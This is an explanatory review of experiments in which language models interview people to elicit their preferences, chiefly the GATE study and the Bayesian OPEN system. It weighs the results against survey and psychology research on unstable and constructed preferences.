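# Language-model preference elicitation experiments and the stability of users' answers

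## What preference elicitation measures, and why some people have no preference to report

Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a person wants or approves of. Pollsters use questionnaires, and economists offer people choices between gambles. Since 2023 researchers have also been trying it with language models. A model interviews someone, and a model then reads the conversation and predicts what that person will decide in cases that did not come up. If this works, software could act on people's wishes without their having to write them all down first. How well it works depends on both the models and the people, some of whom have no settled view to report.

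*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example of a reader who wants a news filter and who likes science, avoids finance and plays tennis. The reader can set up the filter by giving articles a thumbs up or thumbs down, or by writing a paragraph about their tastes. The paragraph in the example covers AI, outer space and the stock market but leaves out tennis, which the reader did not think to mention. In the interview version, the model asks about hobbies and the reader mentions tennis. A filter built on the paragraph would have no particular basis for showing a later article about Serena Williams's serve.

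These methods differ in two ways. A method is passive if the user supplies everything in one go, and interactive if each request depends on what the user has answered so far. And the user may supply either verdicts on examples or free text. That makes four combinations:

| | Passive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Examples** | Supervised learning: the user labels a set of articles | Active learning: the system picks from a fixed pool the article whose label would tell it most, gets the label, and picks again |
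| **Free text** | Prompting: the user writes a description unaided | Interviewing: a language model asks questions and chooses each one in light of earlier answers |

This kind of supervised learning is also called passive learning. A user-written prompt is a description that the user writes alone, and an elicitation interview is a session in which a model asks the user questions. Almost no methods used interviews until language models could hold a conversation, and Li and colleagues built GATE (generative active task elicitation) to fill this gap.

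### How researchers score a method

An interview produces a transcript, and the other three methods produce a paragraph or a set of labels. Researchers give this record to a predictor, a model that guesses how the user will judge new cases. The user judges the same cases without seeing the guesses. These judgements are called held-out because neither the user nor the model saw the cases during elicitation.

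For each case, the predictor gives a probability that the user will say yes. The score, p(correct), is the probability it gave to the answer the user chose. If the predictor puts the chance of a yes at 0.8, p(correct) is 0.8 when the user says yes and 0.2 when the user says no. Li and colleagues preferred this score to counting right and wrong guesses because, in pilot runs, a model that had to answer yes or no tended to give the same answer for the whole test set.

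Suppose the user, asked afresh, would say yes to some case with probability *q*, and the predictor reports *p*. The expected score is then *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). For a user who would say yes eight times in ten, the expected score is 0.68 if the predictor correctly reports 0.8, but 0.8 if it reports 1, so the measure somewhat favors overconfidence. For a user who is in effect tossing a coin, *q* is 0.5 and the expected score is 0.5 whatever the predictor reports, so a better interview cannot raise it. A predictor that has learned nothing about a user with very firm opinions, and so answers 0.5 every time, also scores 0.5, which means the score alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

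The scheme assumes that the user has an answer before anyone asks. Li and colleagues represent a person's preferences as a function *f*, which takes a case *x* (an article, say) and returns a verdict *y*. Elicitation produces a record *s*, from which the predictor builds its own function. The aim is to make the average distance between the two functions small without requiring too much effort from the user. Nothing in *f* represents the time of day, the wording of the question or the conversation the user has just had. Li and colleagues do allow that preferences are "nebulous" and that people introspect badly, but in this model the difficulty is in putting an existing preference into words.

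Psychologists and political scientists have had reasons to doubt that since the 1960s.

### People who answer without a view

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions roughly every two years over four years. On a typical question, only thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

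People may change their minds in two years, but the pattern over three interviews pointed to something else. If opinions drift, someone's second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does, because it is two years more recent. Converse found that both predicted it equally well. The only sensible model Converse could fit to this was a population in two parts, one with fixed opinions and the other answering at random. (If six people in twenty hold a view and the other fourteen answer at random, seven of the fourteen will give the same answer twice by chance, which makes thirteen in twenty.) The model fitted almost perfectly on the question of whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. It fitted less well on other questions, where Converse supposed that a small number of people had really changed their minds. An answer from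 someone who holds no view on the question has since been called a non-attitude.

This finding is still disputed. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) sets out the main replies. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people had stable opinions but ambiguous survey questions measured them badly. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Freeder and colleagues tested this on a panel of Americans interviewed in 1972 and 1976, averaging four economic questions to reduce measurement error. The correlation between people's own positions in the two years was 0.88 among those who could correctly place the presidential candidates on all four issues, and 0.36 among those who could place them on none. Vague questions should have affected both groups, so this looks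 more like a difference in the opinions themselves. They estimate that only about 20 to 40 per cent of citizens have stable views on many policy issues.

Other analysts read the panels differently. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, which uses surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and a statistical model that separates opinion from measurement error, reports surprisingly stable opinions among both the politically sophisticated and the unsophisticated. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both missing opinions and bad questions as the main cause of changed answers. They asked people the same two-way question twice in one sitting, with other questions in between, and across 53 surveys an average of 23 per cent switched. They attribute much of this to "intrinsic human stochasticity", a randomness in how people answer even when they have a view.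 Most of their questions asked people to choose between two made-up profiles, which is quite different from asking about foreign aid or public housing, but the result still weakens the inference that people who change their answer have no opinion. It does not challenge the part of Converse's finding that matters most for elicitation, which is that people will usually give an answer when asked, and you can't tell from a single answer whether they had a view.

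### Answers that depend on how one asks

A second line of evidence concerns people who plainly care about the outcome but still give conflicting answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets of roughly equal average value. In one pair, the first bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the second offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

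A person who prefers the safe bet should put a higher price on it. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. Carelessness alone would also have produced many reversals in the other direction, but 144 students never made one. Lichtenstein and Slovic also fitted a model in which each person has one true preference and sometimes misreports it, but no rate of misreporting could reproduce the data.

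Their explanation is that people think about the two tasks differently. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts downwards, usually not far enough, so they price the $16 bet too high. Choosing between two bets provides no such starting point, so people give more weight to the odds. In a further experiment, 14 carefully instructed students played for real money. The experimenters afterwards explained the inconsistency to 11 of them and pressed them to resolve it. Six changed their answers fairly easily. Three did so only after the experimenter showed how trading the bets back and forth with them could drain their points. Two refused, and insisted that both answers reflected how they felt.

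Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found the effect in patrons of a Las Vegas casino as well as in students. By the time Slovic published *The Construction of Preference* in 1995, economists had spent about fifteen years trying to eliminate it. They raised the stakes, clarified the instructions and, in one case, had economists run the sessions instead of psychologists. They eventually succeeded, but only in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

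Theories of rational choice require what Slovic calls procedure invariance, meaning that a person's ranking of two options should not depend on the method used to get it. Since the ranking does depend on the method, Slovic concludes that people must often form their preferences as they answer, from whatever considerations the task brings to mind. A preference formed this way is called a constructed preference.

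Preference reversals occur with public questions as well as bets. In one study that Slovic reviews, people compared an improvement in air quality with a better computer. They tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41 per cent of them reversed in this way. Constructed preferences of this kind differ from non-attitudes because they draw on real considerations, such as caring about clean air and knowing what computers cost. But another way of asking would have brought up other considerations.

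For the news filter, talking about one's reading and giving a headline a thumbs up are different procedures, so a user might describe a taste for serious science in the interview and then choose a headline about tennis. The transcript could accurately record what the user thought while talking and still predict the held-out judgements poorly.

### How a preference settles

Some preferences do come from experience. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) gives the example of two parents shopping for a pushchair. The expectant father doesn't know whether to choose a heavy one, which might be steadier, or a light one, which might be easier to steer. The mother, who has already owned a heavy one, knows exactly what she wants.

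To study how preferences stabilize, Hoeffler and Ariely used something people had no existing tastes in: unpleasant noises, which varied in loudness, length and the number of points a listener earned for enduring them. The 84 students began in one of four ways: reading descriptions of the noises, hearing them, making easy choices in which one option was plainly worse, or making hard choices in which a gain on one feature meant a loss on another. Everyone then made 45 choices and rated the noises, and the researchers counted how often each person's choices contradicted their ratings. The total number of contradictions did not differ reliably between groups. But the group that began with hard choices showed no significant trend in consistency, while the other three grew more consistent over the 45 choices. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that the early trade-offs had already stabilized the hard-choice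 group's preferences. Yet that group felt less sure of its preferences than the group that began with easy choices, so how confident users sound is a poor test of whether their answers will stay the same.

In a later study, 39 students chose among microwave ovens, three at a time, over twelve rounds. The share of choices that contradicted their final ratings fell from 60 per cent in the first half to 49 per cent in the second. Random choices would have contradicted the ratings about 67 per cent of the time, so practice helped, but not much. An elicitation session also gives users practice, so someone who starts with no view on a trade-off may well form one during the session.

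### Prediction, repetition and prior existence

A good score on held-out judgements does not by itself show that the system has found out what the user wants, because that conclusion combines three questions that need different evidence.

- **Can the model predict the next answer?** This is what p(correct) measures.
- **Would the person repeat the answer?** To find out, someone has to put the question again. One measure is retest agreement, the share of questions a person answers the same way on two occasions.
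- **Did the view exist before the question?** Nobody can observe this directly. The evidence has to come from what people say before any interview, or from whether their answers survive a change of wording or method.

Having a prior preference, answering consistently and answering predictably can occur in almost any combination. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their bets to produce reversals and got them, so an answer can be predictable to someone who knows how people construct it, even if it did not exist beforehand. The students who heard the noises had no prior tastes to report, yet their answers became more consistent. If Jenke and King are right, people with real opinions will contradict themselves within a single sitting. The tennis player has a real and lasting interest that a predictor working from the written paragraph would miss.

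*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises the same worry about the ratings that companies use to train language models, and proposes sorting those ratings by how much of a preference each one reflects. Elicitation interviews raise a further difficulty, because the user may form a view during the conversation that is supposed to reveal it.

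## The 2023 comparison of interviews, written prompts and labelled examples

Li and colleagues posted their test of GATE on 17 October 2023 and published a revised version in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They gave 388 people five minutes each to convey their preferences by one of six methods, three of which were interviews, and then measured how well OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted the participants' decisions. The best kind of interview did as well as the alternatives or better, most clearly on news articles. But part of its lead came from getting useful information early, and the lead is less certain when the methods are compared only on their results after five minutes.

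### Trading effort against error

Li and colleagues express the aim of predicting people well without wearing them out as a quantity to minimize, averaged over users and over the sessions those users might have:

*α* · *C*(*s*) + *β* · *A*(*f*, *f̂*(*s*))

- *f* is the function that stands for the user's preferences.
- *s* is the record that elicitation leaves behind.
- *C*(*s*) is what the record cost the user, which one could measure in minutes spent or words typed.
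- *f̂*(*s*) is the predictor's imitation of *f*, built from the record.
- *A* is the distance between the two functions, meaning the average gap between the user's verdict and the prediction over a range of cases.
- *α* and *β* are weights that set how much the designer cares about effort and about error.

The designer controls the elicitation policy, the rule that decides what to ask next. A policy that asks a hundred questions may make *A* very small, but *C* will be large.

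If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the gap between the verdict and the prediction is 1 minus p(correct), so raising the average p(correct) is the same as shrinking *A*.

Li and colleagues held the time roughly constant at five minutes, compared the methods on accuracy, and separately asked people how demanding they had found the session. They did not minimize the full expression or give *α* or *β* a value.

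### How the interviews work

The interviewer is GPT-4 with a short set of instructions. For news articles, the instructions are to learn what topics the user likes to read about, to go for breadth rather than depth, and not to assume that any answer is complete. After these come the transcript so far and a request for the single most informative question that the conversation has not already covered. The question should be "bite-sized" and free of unexplained jargon. GPT-4 writes one question, the user answers in as much detail as they like, and the program adds both to the transcript and sends it all back to GPT-4. This repeats until the five minutes are up.

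GATE relies on GPT-4's interpretation of "most informative" and does not calculate how informative a question would be. Some older active learning systems instead estimate how unsure the model is about each candidate example and choose examples on that basis. Li and colleagues first let people chat freely with the model, but it repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the latest reply and lost track of the task, so they restricted each session to one of three formats. The excerpts below, printed in the 2023 version of the paper, come from real sessions about when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

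In the generated-examples method, participants judge specific cases that the model writes, so the cases aren't limited to a fixed pool. One participant judged a case in which someone trying to feed their family stole from a large corporation that would hardly notice the loss. The participant replied that they probably wouldn't have a problem with it, but that stealing to get back at the corporation would be different.

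Yes-or-no questions can be more general than a single case and are still easy to answer. When asked whether it is ethical to steal bread to feed a starving child, one participant said yes, because it helps a child in need. The model's next question was about someone who could afford the bread but found the store closed. The participant said no, because the thief would damage the store.

With open-ended questions, the model can ask anything, and users answer in their own words. It asked one participant how extreme hunger or poverty affects the ethics of stealing a loaf of bread. The participant called stealing wrong but added, "I don't think stealing bread for survival is immoral, it's survival."

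The last answer covers a large class of cases at once, but the predictor has to infer what counts as survival. The first two settle particular cases, and the reasons the participants volunteered give some information about others. Open-ended questions can also reveal information that a list of topics would miss. In a session about articles, a participant who was asked which online communities they took part in said they used Reddit to fine-tune what they saw and disliked any feed that was too generic.

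In the prediction step, GPT-4 receives the finished transcript and one held-out case at a time, and must make its best guess if uncertain. The same model handles the written paragraphs and labelled examples in the same way, so the experiment compares the records that the methods produce.

### The people, the test cases and the baselines

Li and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks. In the first, participants said whether they would like to read each of 16 articles from popular newspapers and magazines, based on its source, title and a one-paragraph description. In the second, they judged whether stealing a loaf of bread was morally permissible in 28 situations, which the researchers wrote with a range of moral philosophies in mind. In the third, they decided whether each of 54 strings of text looked like a well-formed email address. The researchers based the strings on the international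 standard for addresses and varied features such as special characters and length.

The instructions for the email task asked participants for their intuition about what an email address could look like, which is not really a preference. In the 2023 version, the task represents gathering requirements for a piece of software. In the 2025 version, it represents finding out what someone already believes about a subject, for example before teaching them. The task is a fair test of whether an interview helps people put their ideas into words, but it is weaker evidence about whether an interview can find out what they want.

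The study compared the interviews with three baselines. The first was a user-written prompt, a short paragraph that participants had up to five minutes to write. In the second, passive learning, participants labelled articles drawn at random from the Microsoft News Dataset, a collection of 160,000, until time ran out. The labels were then added to GPT-4's prompt, not used to train a new model.

The third baseline, active learning, used a program that sorted the news articles into 15 clusters of similar texts and showed participants one from each cluster in turn. This guaranteed variety, but participants' answers did not affect which article they saw next, so in the terms used here it was a form of passive learning. Li and colleagues chose this method after finding no significant difference, in trials with simulated users, between it, random selection, and picking the article whose label the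 model was least sure of.

Li and colleagues ran the two labelling baselines only for articles, because they had no ready pool of examples for the other two subjects. The participants were divided as follows:

| Method | Articles | Bread theft | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive learning | 30 | – | – |
| Active learning from a pool | 31 | – | – |
| User-written prompt | 30 | 30 | 26 |
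| Interview: generated examples | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Interview: yes-or-no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Interview: open-ended questions | 31 | 31 | 19 |
| Total | 183 | 121 | 84 |

The finding that interviews beat labelling comes from only one subject area, in which 61 people did the labelling, while the comparison with written prompts covers all three.

All the participants spoke English and lived in the United States. Most came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and the researchers also recruited from university computer science programs for the email task. Each person used only one method, so every comparison is between different groups of people, the smallest of which had 19 members. Li and colleagues used permutation tests to check whether a gap between an interview method and a baseline could be due to chance. These tests shuffle people's scores between the two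 groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. The researchers registered the experiments and analyses in advance.

Elicitation can help only if people disagree, because otherwise a model could predict everyone's answers equally well without asking. Li and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit when people split evenly and 0 when they all agree. The average over the test questions was 0.77 bits, about the entropy of a yes-or-no question on which 77 per cent of people give the same answer. People disagreed much more than this on some questions, and hardly disagreed on many others.

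The chatbot kept asking questions until the five-minute limit, whereas people writing a prompt could submit it whenever they were satisfied. Those who submitted early spent less time than people in interviews, which could explain some of the interviews' advantage.

### Results on a score that rewards speed

The main measure accounts for how fast each method works. After every minute of a session, Li and colleagues gave the predictor the transcript so far and calculated how much the average p(correct) had risen from its value before the session. The score is the area under the curve of this rise plotted against time.

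Suppose one method raises p(correct) by 0.10 in the first minute and then adds nothing, while another adds 0.02 in each of the five minutes. Both finish 0.10 above where they started, but the area under the first curve is 0.45 and the area under the second is 0.25, so the first method scores nearly twice as high. Rewarding early gains makes sense if users are likely to give up partway through. It makes less sense for someone who sets up a news filter once and uses it for a year, because they would mostly care about the final p(correct). The clock also excludes the time people spent waiting for GPT-4 to respond, so sessions took longer than the scored time.

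By this measure, all three kinds of interview did better than asking users nothing. The improvement was statistically significant for all three on articles and bread theft, but only for generated examples on email addresses. The paper shows the sizes of the gains only in charts, so the comparisons below cover only which method did better.

Open-ended questions beat all three baselines on articles by a statistically significant margin. This is the study's best evidence for interviews because the article test had the most participants, included every baseline, and concerned something people plainly have preferences about.

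One likely reason is that a label carries little information. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, make the general point that two options usually differ in many ways at once, so a choice between them does not show which difference mattered. A thumbs down on a story about the stock market might mean that the reader dislikes finance, dislikes that newspaper or has seen enough headlines of that kind. A reader who says they never read about finance gives the reason in one sentence. Enough labels might also identify it, but people can label only a limited number of articles in five minutes.

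Open-ended questions again did significantly better than written prompts on the email address task, but the predictor did slightly worse with the written prompts than with no information about the user. Li and colleagues say that this could be noise, though they also found people whose written rules did not match their later judgements. The instructions may also have hurt the written prompts, because they invited the writers to imagine a regex, a pattern programmers use to check text, and someone who had never seen one might have found that hard. Open-ended questions did not do significantly better than asking nothing on this task, so their advantage over written prompts reflects the weakness of the prompts as much as the strength of the interview.

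Open-ended questions and written prompts did not differ significantly on bread theft, and Li and colleagues describe the two as matching. But with 30 or 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction. People may also find it easier to write down a moral rule about theft than to list everything they like to read, in which case an interview would have less to add. The experiment was not designed to test that explanation.

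### What remains after five minutes

When Li and colleagues compared the average p(correct) at the end of the five minutes, interviews still generally scored higher, but the differences were no longer always significant. They interpret this as a sign that interviews reach a high level sooner and then stagnate, and that beyond some point more questions may not be worth asking. Reaching that level sooner would help a user with little patience. The result leaves open whether people given ten minutes to write, or a chance to revise their paragraph after seeing a few examples, would do as well.

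The second check used a different score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If one case the user said yes to and one they said no to are picked at random, AUROC is the probability that the predictor rated the first as more likely to get a yes. A predictor that always ranks the two correctly scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. Only the order of the predictions matters, so adding 0.1 to all of them would leave the score unchanged.

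Average p(correct) can rise while AUROC stays the same. For example, suppose a reader would accept 4 of the 16 articles, and a predictor starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. Its average p(correct) is 0.5. If the interview shows that the reader is hard to please, the predictor might lower every probability to 0.3. Its average p(correct) then rises to 0.6, because it gives 0.7 to the right answer on 12 articles and 0.3 on the other 4. But every article still has the same probability, so the predictor doesn't rank the four acceptable articles above the rest, and its AUROC stays at 0.5. A news filter needs that ranking to choose which articles to show.

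On AUROC, the overall pattern across methods was the same, but the improvements were smaller, particularly for open-ended questions, and the scores varied more, so fewer of the differences were significant. This comparison also used the area under a curve over time, so speed still raised a method's score. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to GPT-4's difficulty in producing probabilities that are comparable across questions. The gains may also be smaller because some of the rise in p(correct) came from learning how often a person tends to say yes, as with the reader above. In that case, the predictor learned less about particular articles from the interviews than the main score implies.

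### How the claims changed between versions

The two versions have the same number of participants in each group but differ in emphasis. In 2023, Li and colleagues wrote that interviews were "often more informative" than prompts or labels. They reported that interviews improved on written prompts in 6 of 10 settings by p(correct) and in 7 of 10 by the area under the curve, although three kinds of question on three subjects would make nine settings. They singled out yes-or-no questions, which beat written prompts in every setting, but noted that they had too few participants to establish this for bread theft.

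The 2025 version puts open-ended questions first and summarizes their results by subject, as significantly better on articles and emails and equal on moral judgements. This is consistent with the 2023 version, whose remark about yes-or-no questions concerned only written prompts and which already reported that open-ended questions beat both kinds of labelling on articles. But the newer summary is easier to misread, because it describes the best of three kinds of interview, and the emphasis on that kind came after the results were known. When researchers try several versions of a method, the best result is usually partly due to luck, so a repeat of the experiment would probably show a smaller lead. The earlier count, in which interviews failed to beat a simple paragraph in three or four settings out of ten, gives a better idea of how interviews did as a group.

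The 2025 version also makes clear that *A* is a distance, so lower values are better. The first version minimized a sum that included "human-predictor alignment", which taken literally would mean making the predictions worse.

### How demanding people found it

After the session and before seeing the test cases, participants rated its mental demand from 1 (very little) to 7 (very high), using wording from a standard NASA workload questionnaire. They generally found interviews no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less demanding. The difference was clearest when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no.

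Participants who wrote a prompt rated how demanding it was to write their answer, while everyone else rated how demanding it was to interact with the chatbot. People may have differed on whether typing long replies counted as interacting with the chatbot. Each participant tried only one method, so none could say which they found easier.

Open-ended questions gave the best overall results on the main score, but people did not rate them among the easiest formats. The choice between open-ended and yes-or-no questions therefore depends on how much extra effort a given gain in accuracy is worth, which is what *α* and *β* are meant to specify.

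### Reruns with Mixtral and GPT-4o

To see whether the results depended on GPT-4, Li and colleagues used Mixtral, one of the best openly available models in February 2024, to repeat part of the study on articles. They compared interviews by Mixtral, interviews by GPT-4 and user-written prompts, and had each model make predictions from all three. (They mention open-ended questions when describing the experiment, but yes-or-no questions when listing the conditions.) Mixtral performed about as well as GPT-4 at both interviewing and predicting.

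Its interviews were clearly flawed, however, because Mixtral's questions tended to stay on the first interest a user mentioned. After one participant said that they loved post-apocalyptic fiction, the questions moved to real-life emergency preparedness, then disaster planning, then food storage and water purification. More than ten turns into the session, the participant asked to talk about something else and brought up running. Mixtral's next question was whether they had read any articles about how running builds resilience in emergencies.

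Mixtral was given the same instructions as GPT-4, including the one to favor breadth over depth. If interviews like this one were common, it is surprising that Mixtral's scores held up so well. A predictor may be able to do reasonably well on 16 popular articles with only a rough idea of the reader, in which case average p(correct) is not a very sensitive test of question quality. The study also paid people to finish, so it would miss those who would give up on such an interview in real use.

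For the second rerun, Li and colleagues gave the existing transcripts to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and had it make the predictions. Open-ended questions again significantly outperformed every baseline on articles, and the results on bread theft changed little. On email addresses, however, open-ended questions now lagged behind, even though the transcripts were the same.

Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was more easily misled by noisy answers than GPT-4. In their example, a user said no when asked whether an email address should contain at least one period after the @ sign, and later accepted "user@domain.edu". GPT-4o had predicted that the user would reject that address, while GPT-4 had predicted that they would accept it. But the user's answers are consistent if they meant that a period is optional. In that case, GPT-4o misinterpreted a short reply that a follow-up question could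 have clarified.

### Evidence from newer models

The main experiment used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and all three models are now several generations old. Newer models might ask better questions. They might also infer more from a short paragraph, which would help the written prompts. The GPT-4o rerun shows that the methods' relative performance can change with the predictor, so the 2023 rankings may not hold for current systems. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with real users and a model from 2025 or 2026, but some recent work covers parts of it.

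Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, used GATE as a baseline for their system, CLIPR. In their tests, a model chooses between several acceptable actions, such as which drink to bring with a sandwich, but only one fits the user's tastes. CLIPR also interviews the user, but it first uses sample tasks to choose its questions, and then turns the answers into a list of rules. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the user's preference on three datasets, averaged over several language models.

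| Information given to the model | AmbiK | Housekeep | Mobile M. |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 50.3 | 28.0 | 30.8 |
| GATE interview | 64.0 | 33.8 | 60.3 |
| Examples with the correct answers | 82.8 | 38.1 | 27.4 |
| Rules drawn from labelled examples | 75.3 | 35.5 | 31.0 |
| CLIPR | 83.3 | 47.8 | 67.1 |

GATE did better than the request alone on all three datasets, which agrees with the 2023 finding that an interview is better than nothing. Compared with labelled examples, it was far ahead on one dataset and far behind on another, and on Housekeep the gap was small relative to the spread of the results. These figures come from datasets rather than live participants, and a dataset can provide labels without anyone getting tired. In the 2023 study, labelling was limited to the same five minutes as interviewing. Even so, the results count against any general rule that interviews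 beat examples. CLIPR's lead over GATE also suggests that the 2023 experiment did not show interviews at their best. In a separate study with 30 people, CLIPR was again more accurate than the baselines.

In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026), a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, interviewed 30 people in their twenties about what they find beautiful. Each person also rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5, and the researchers held back 45 of these for testing. A conventional image model trained on the other ratings was off by 0.561 points on average. The full system used the interview to come up with describable features of the photographs, such as their subject or mood, and combined these with the image model's predictions. Its average error was 0.549, a statistically significant improvement of about 2 per cent.

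That is a small gain, but the image model already had up to 255 of the person's own ratings to learn from, many more than most people would give a news filter. An interview probably helps most when there are few examples. The system with the interview also had the new features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the interview's effect. None of the participants wrote a description of their own tastes, so the study doesn't show whether an interview would have worked better than a written description.

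Labelled examples can also be combined with verbal corrections. Andreas, who helped to develop GATE, ran two preregistered experiments with Wojtowicz and colleagues, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on movies with 449. Participants chose between two options, and after each choice the system showed them in plain language what it would infer, for instance that they love emotional films. In one version they could confirm or remove each statement, and in another they could change how strongly it applied. The system predicted held-out choices better when it used these corrections as well as the choices themselves. Unlike an interviewer, it did not base its questions on earlier answers. But the method addresses the weakness of labels in the 2023 study, because users can say which feature of a film mattered without describing their tastes from scratch.

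## How later systems choose questions, and what simulated users can show

GATE relies on GPT-4 to pick the most informative question. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduced OPEN, a system that chooses questions by calculation instead. OPEN estimates how much a user cares about each of ten topics, then works out which question should most reduce the uncertainty in those estimates. In a study with real users, it predicted choices between news articles better than a language model alone.

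Several later systems build on GATE or OPEN, but their developers tested some of them only on simulated users, which are language models or programs that play the person being interviewed. These tests can show whether a system finds an existing preference, but not what it does with people who have no view, because a simulated user normally starts with one.

### How OPEN picks a question

OPEN divides the work between GPT-4, which handles the language, and a statistical model, which keeps track of what the answers imply.

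1. GPT-4 lists ten topics that might affect which articles people read, such as science, sport and food, and ranks them by likely importance.
2. The statistical model gives each topic a weight, which is positive if the user likes the topic and negative if they dislike it. At the start, the likely values of every weight center on zero. They spread more widely for the topics GPT-4 ranked higher, on the assumption that people differ more about these.
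3. The program considers every possible comparison between two options, each of which combines two topics. Ten topics make 45 options and 990 comparisons. It picks the comparison that it expects to be most informative.
4. GPT-4 puts this comparison into words and invents a headline and a one-sentence description for each option.
5. The user picks option A or option B, and the program updates the weights.
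6. To make a prediction, GPT-4 rates two real articles on the ten topics, and the program uses the weights to work out which one the user is more likely to choose.

The program needs a rule that connects weights to choices. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(user picks *A* over *B*) = σ(*θ* · *φ*(*A*) − *θ* · *φ*(*B*))

Here *θ* is the list of weights and *φ*(*A*) records which topics option *A* contains, so *θ* · *φ*(*A*) is the sum of the weights on those topics. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns the difference between the two options' sums into a probability. Equal sums give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Under this model, even people with real preferences answer somewhat inconsistently, and more so when the sums are close.

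To compare possible questions, OPEN calculates the expected information gain of each question *q*:

EIG(*q*) = *H*(*θ*) − Σ *p*(*y* | *q*) · *H*(*θ* | *q*, *y*)

*H* is entropy, which here measures how uncertain the system is about the user's weights. The first term is the uncertainty before the question. The second is the uncertainty that would remain after each possible answer *y*, averaged according to how likely each answer is. A question scores well if both answers are plausible and each would rule out many possible weights.

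OPEN cannot calculate these quantities exactly for ten weights at once, so it keeps a large sample of possible users, each with a complete set of weights. After each answer, it gives more importance to the possible users who would probably have answered that way, then draws a new sample based on them.

### One answer, worked through

Suppose there are only two types of user, and the system considers them equally likely. The first type has a weight of 2 on science and 0 on sport, written (2, 0). The second type has weights (0, 2). The system asks the user to choose between a science article and a sport article. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first type picks science with probability σ(2) = 0.88, and the second with probability σ(−2) = 0.12.

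If the user picks science, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that they are the first type:

(0.50 × 0.88) / (0.50 × 0.88 + 0.50 × 0.12) = 0.88

One answer therefore raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88. Either answer reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, so the expected gain is 0.47 bits. If the system instead offered a choice between a science article and an article on neither topic, the expected gain would be only 0.13 bits, because the second type would choose at random. OPEN would therefore ask the first question.

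Suppose the user doesn't care whether they read about science or sport, and picks at random. Picking science raises the probability of the first type to 0.88, as before, and picking sport raises the probability of the second type to 0.88. Either way, the system's estimate moves as far as it would for someone with a strong preference, and the system calculates the same information gain.

Adding a third, indifferent type with weights (0, 0) does not solve the problem by itself. If all three types are equally likely at first, the indifferent type picks science with probability 0.5, which is also the average for the other two. A choice of science therefore leaves the probability that the user is indifferent exactly where it was, at one third. Asking the same question again does help. Two different answers raise the probability of indifference to 0.54, and two matching answers lower it to 0.24.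 (This assumes that the user considers the question afresh. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it just to be consistent.)

OPEN's real model covers every combination of weights, including equal ones, so it allows for indifference in principle. But its users had to choose A or B. Once they have answered a question, repeating it is usually less informative by OPEN's measure than asking about something else, so the program tends to move on. A "no preference" button would help users who know they are indifferent. It might help less with people who have never thought about the matter, since many of them will pick an answer anyway, as Converse's survey respondents seem to have done.

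### Which questions and which predictor

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on news articles with English speakers in the United States recruited through Prolific. Participants answered questions for five minutes. They then read the headlines and opening lines of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles, on subjects from cooking to the conflict in Myanmar, and chose the article they preferred in each pair.

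The experiment varied both the source of the questions and the method of prediction:

| Questions | Predictor | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN's comparisons | OPEN | 44 |
| GPT-4's comparisons | OPEN | 48 |
| OPEN's comparisons, not put into words | OPEN | 39 |
| OPEN's comparisons | GPT-4 | 44 |
| GPT-4's comparisons | GPT-4 | 41 |
| GPT-4's open-ended questions | GPT-4 | 39 |

In the third condition, people saw each option as a row of numbers and had to look up which topics the numbers stood for.

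As in the GATE study, the score was the area under a curve of improvement over time, but this curve tracked the share of correct predictions instead of the average p(correct), so the score did not favor an overconfident predictor.

OPEN scored highest when it both chose the questions and made the predictions. The score fell when GPT-4 took over either task. It also fell when participants had to interpret rows of numbers instead of reading questions in words, and one of them reported being "thoroughly confused".

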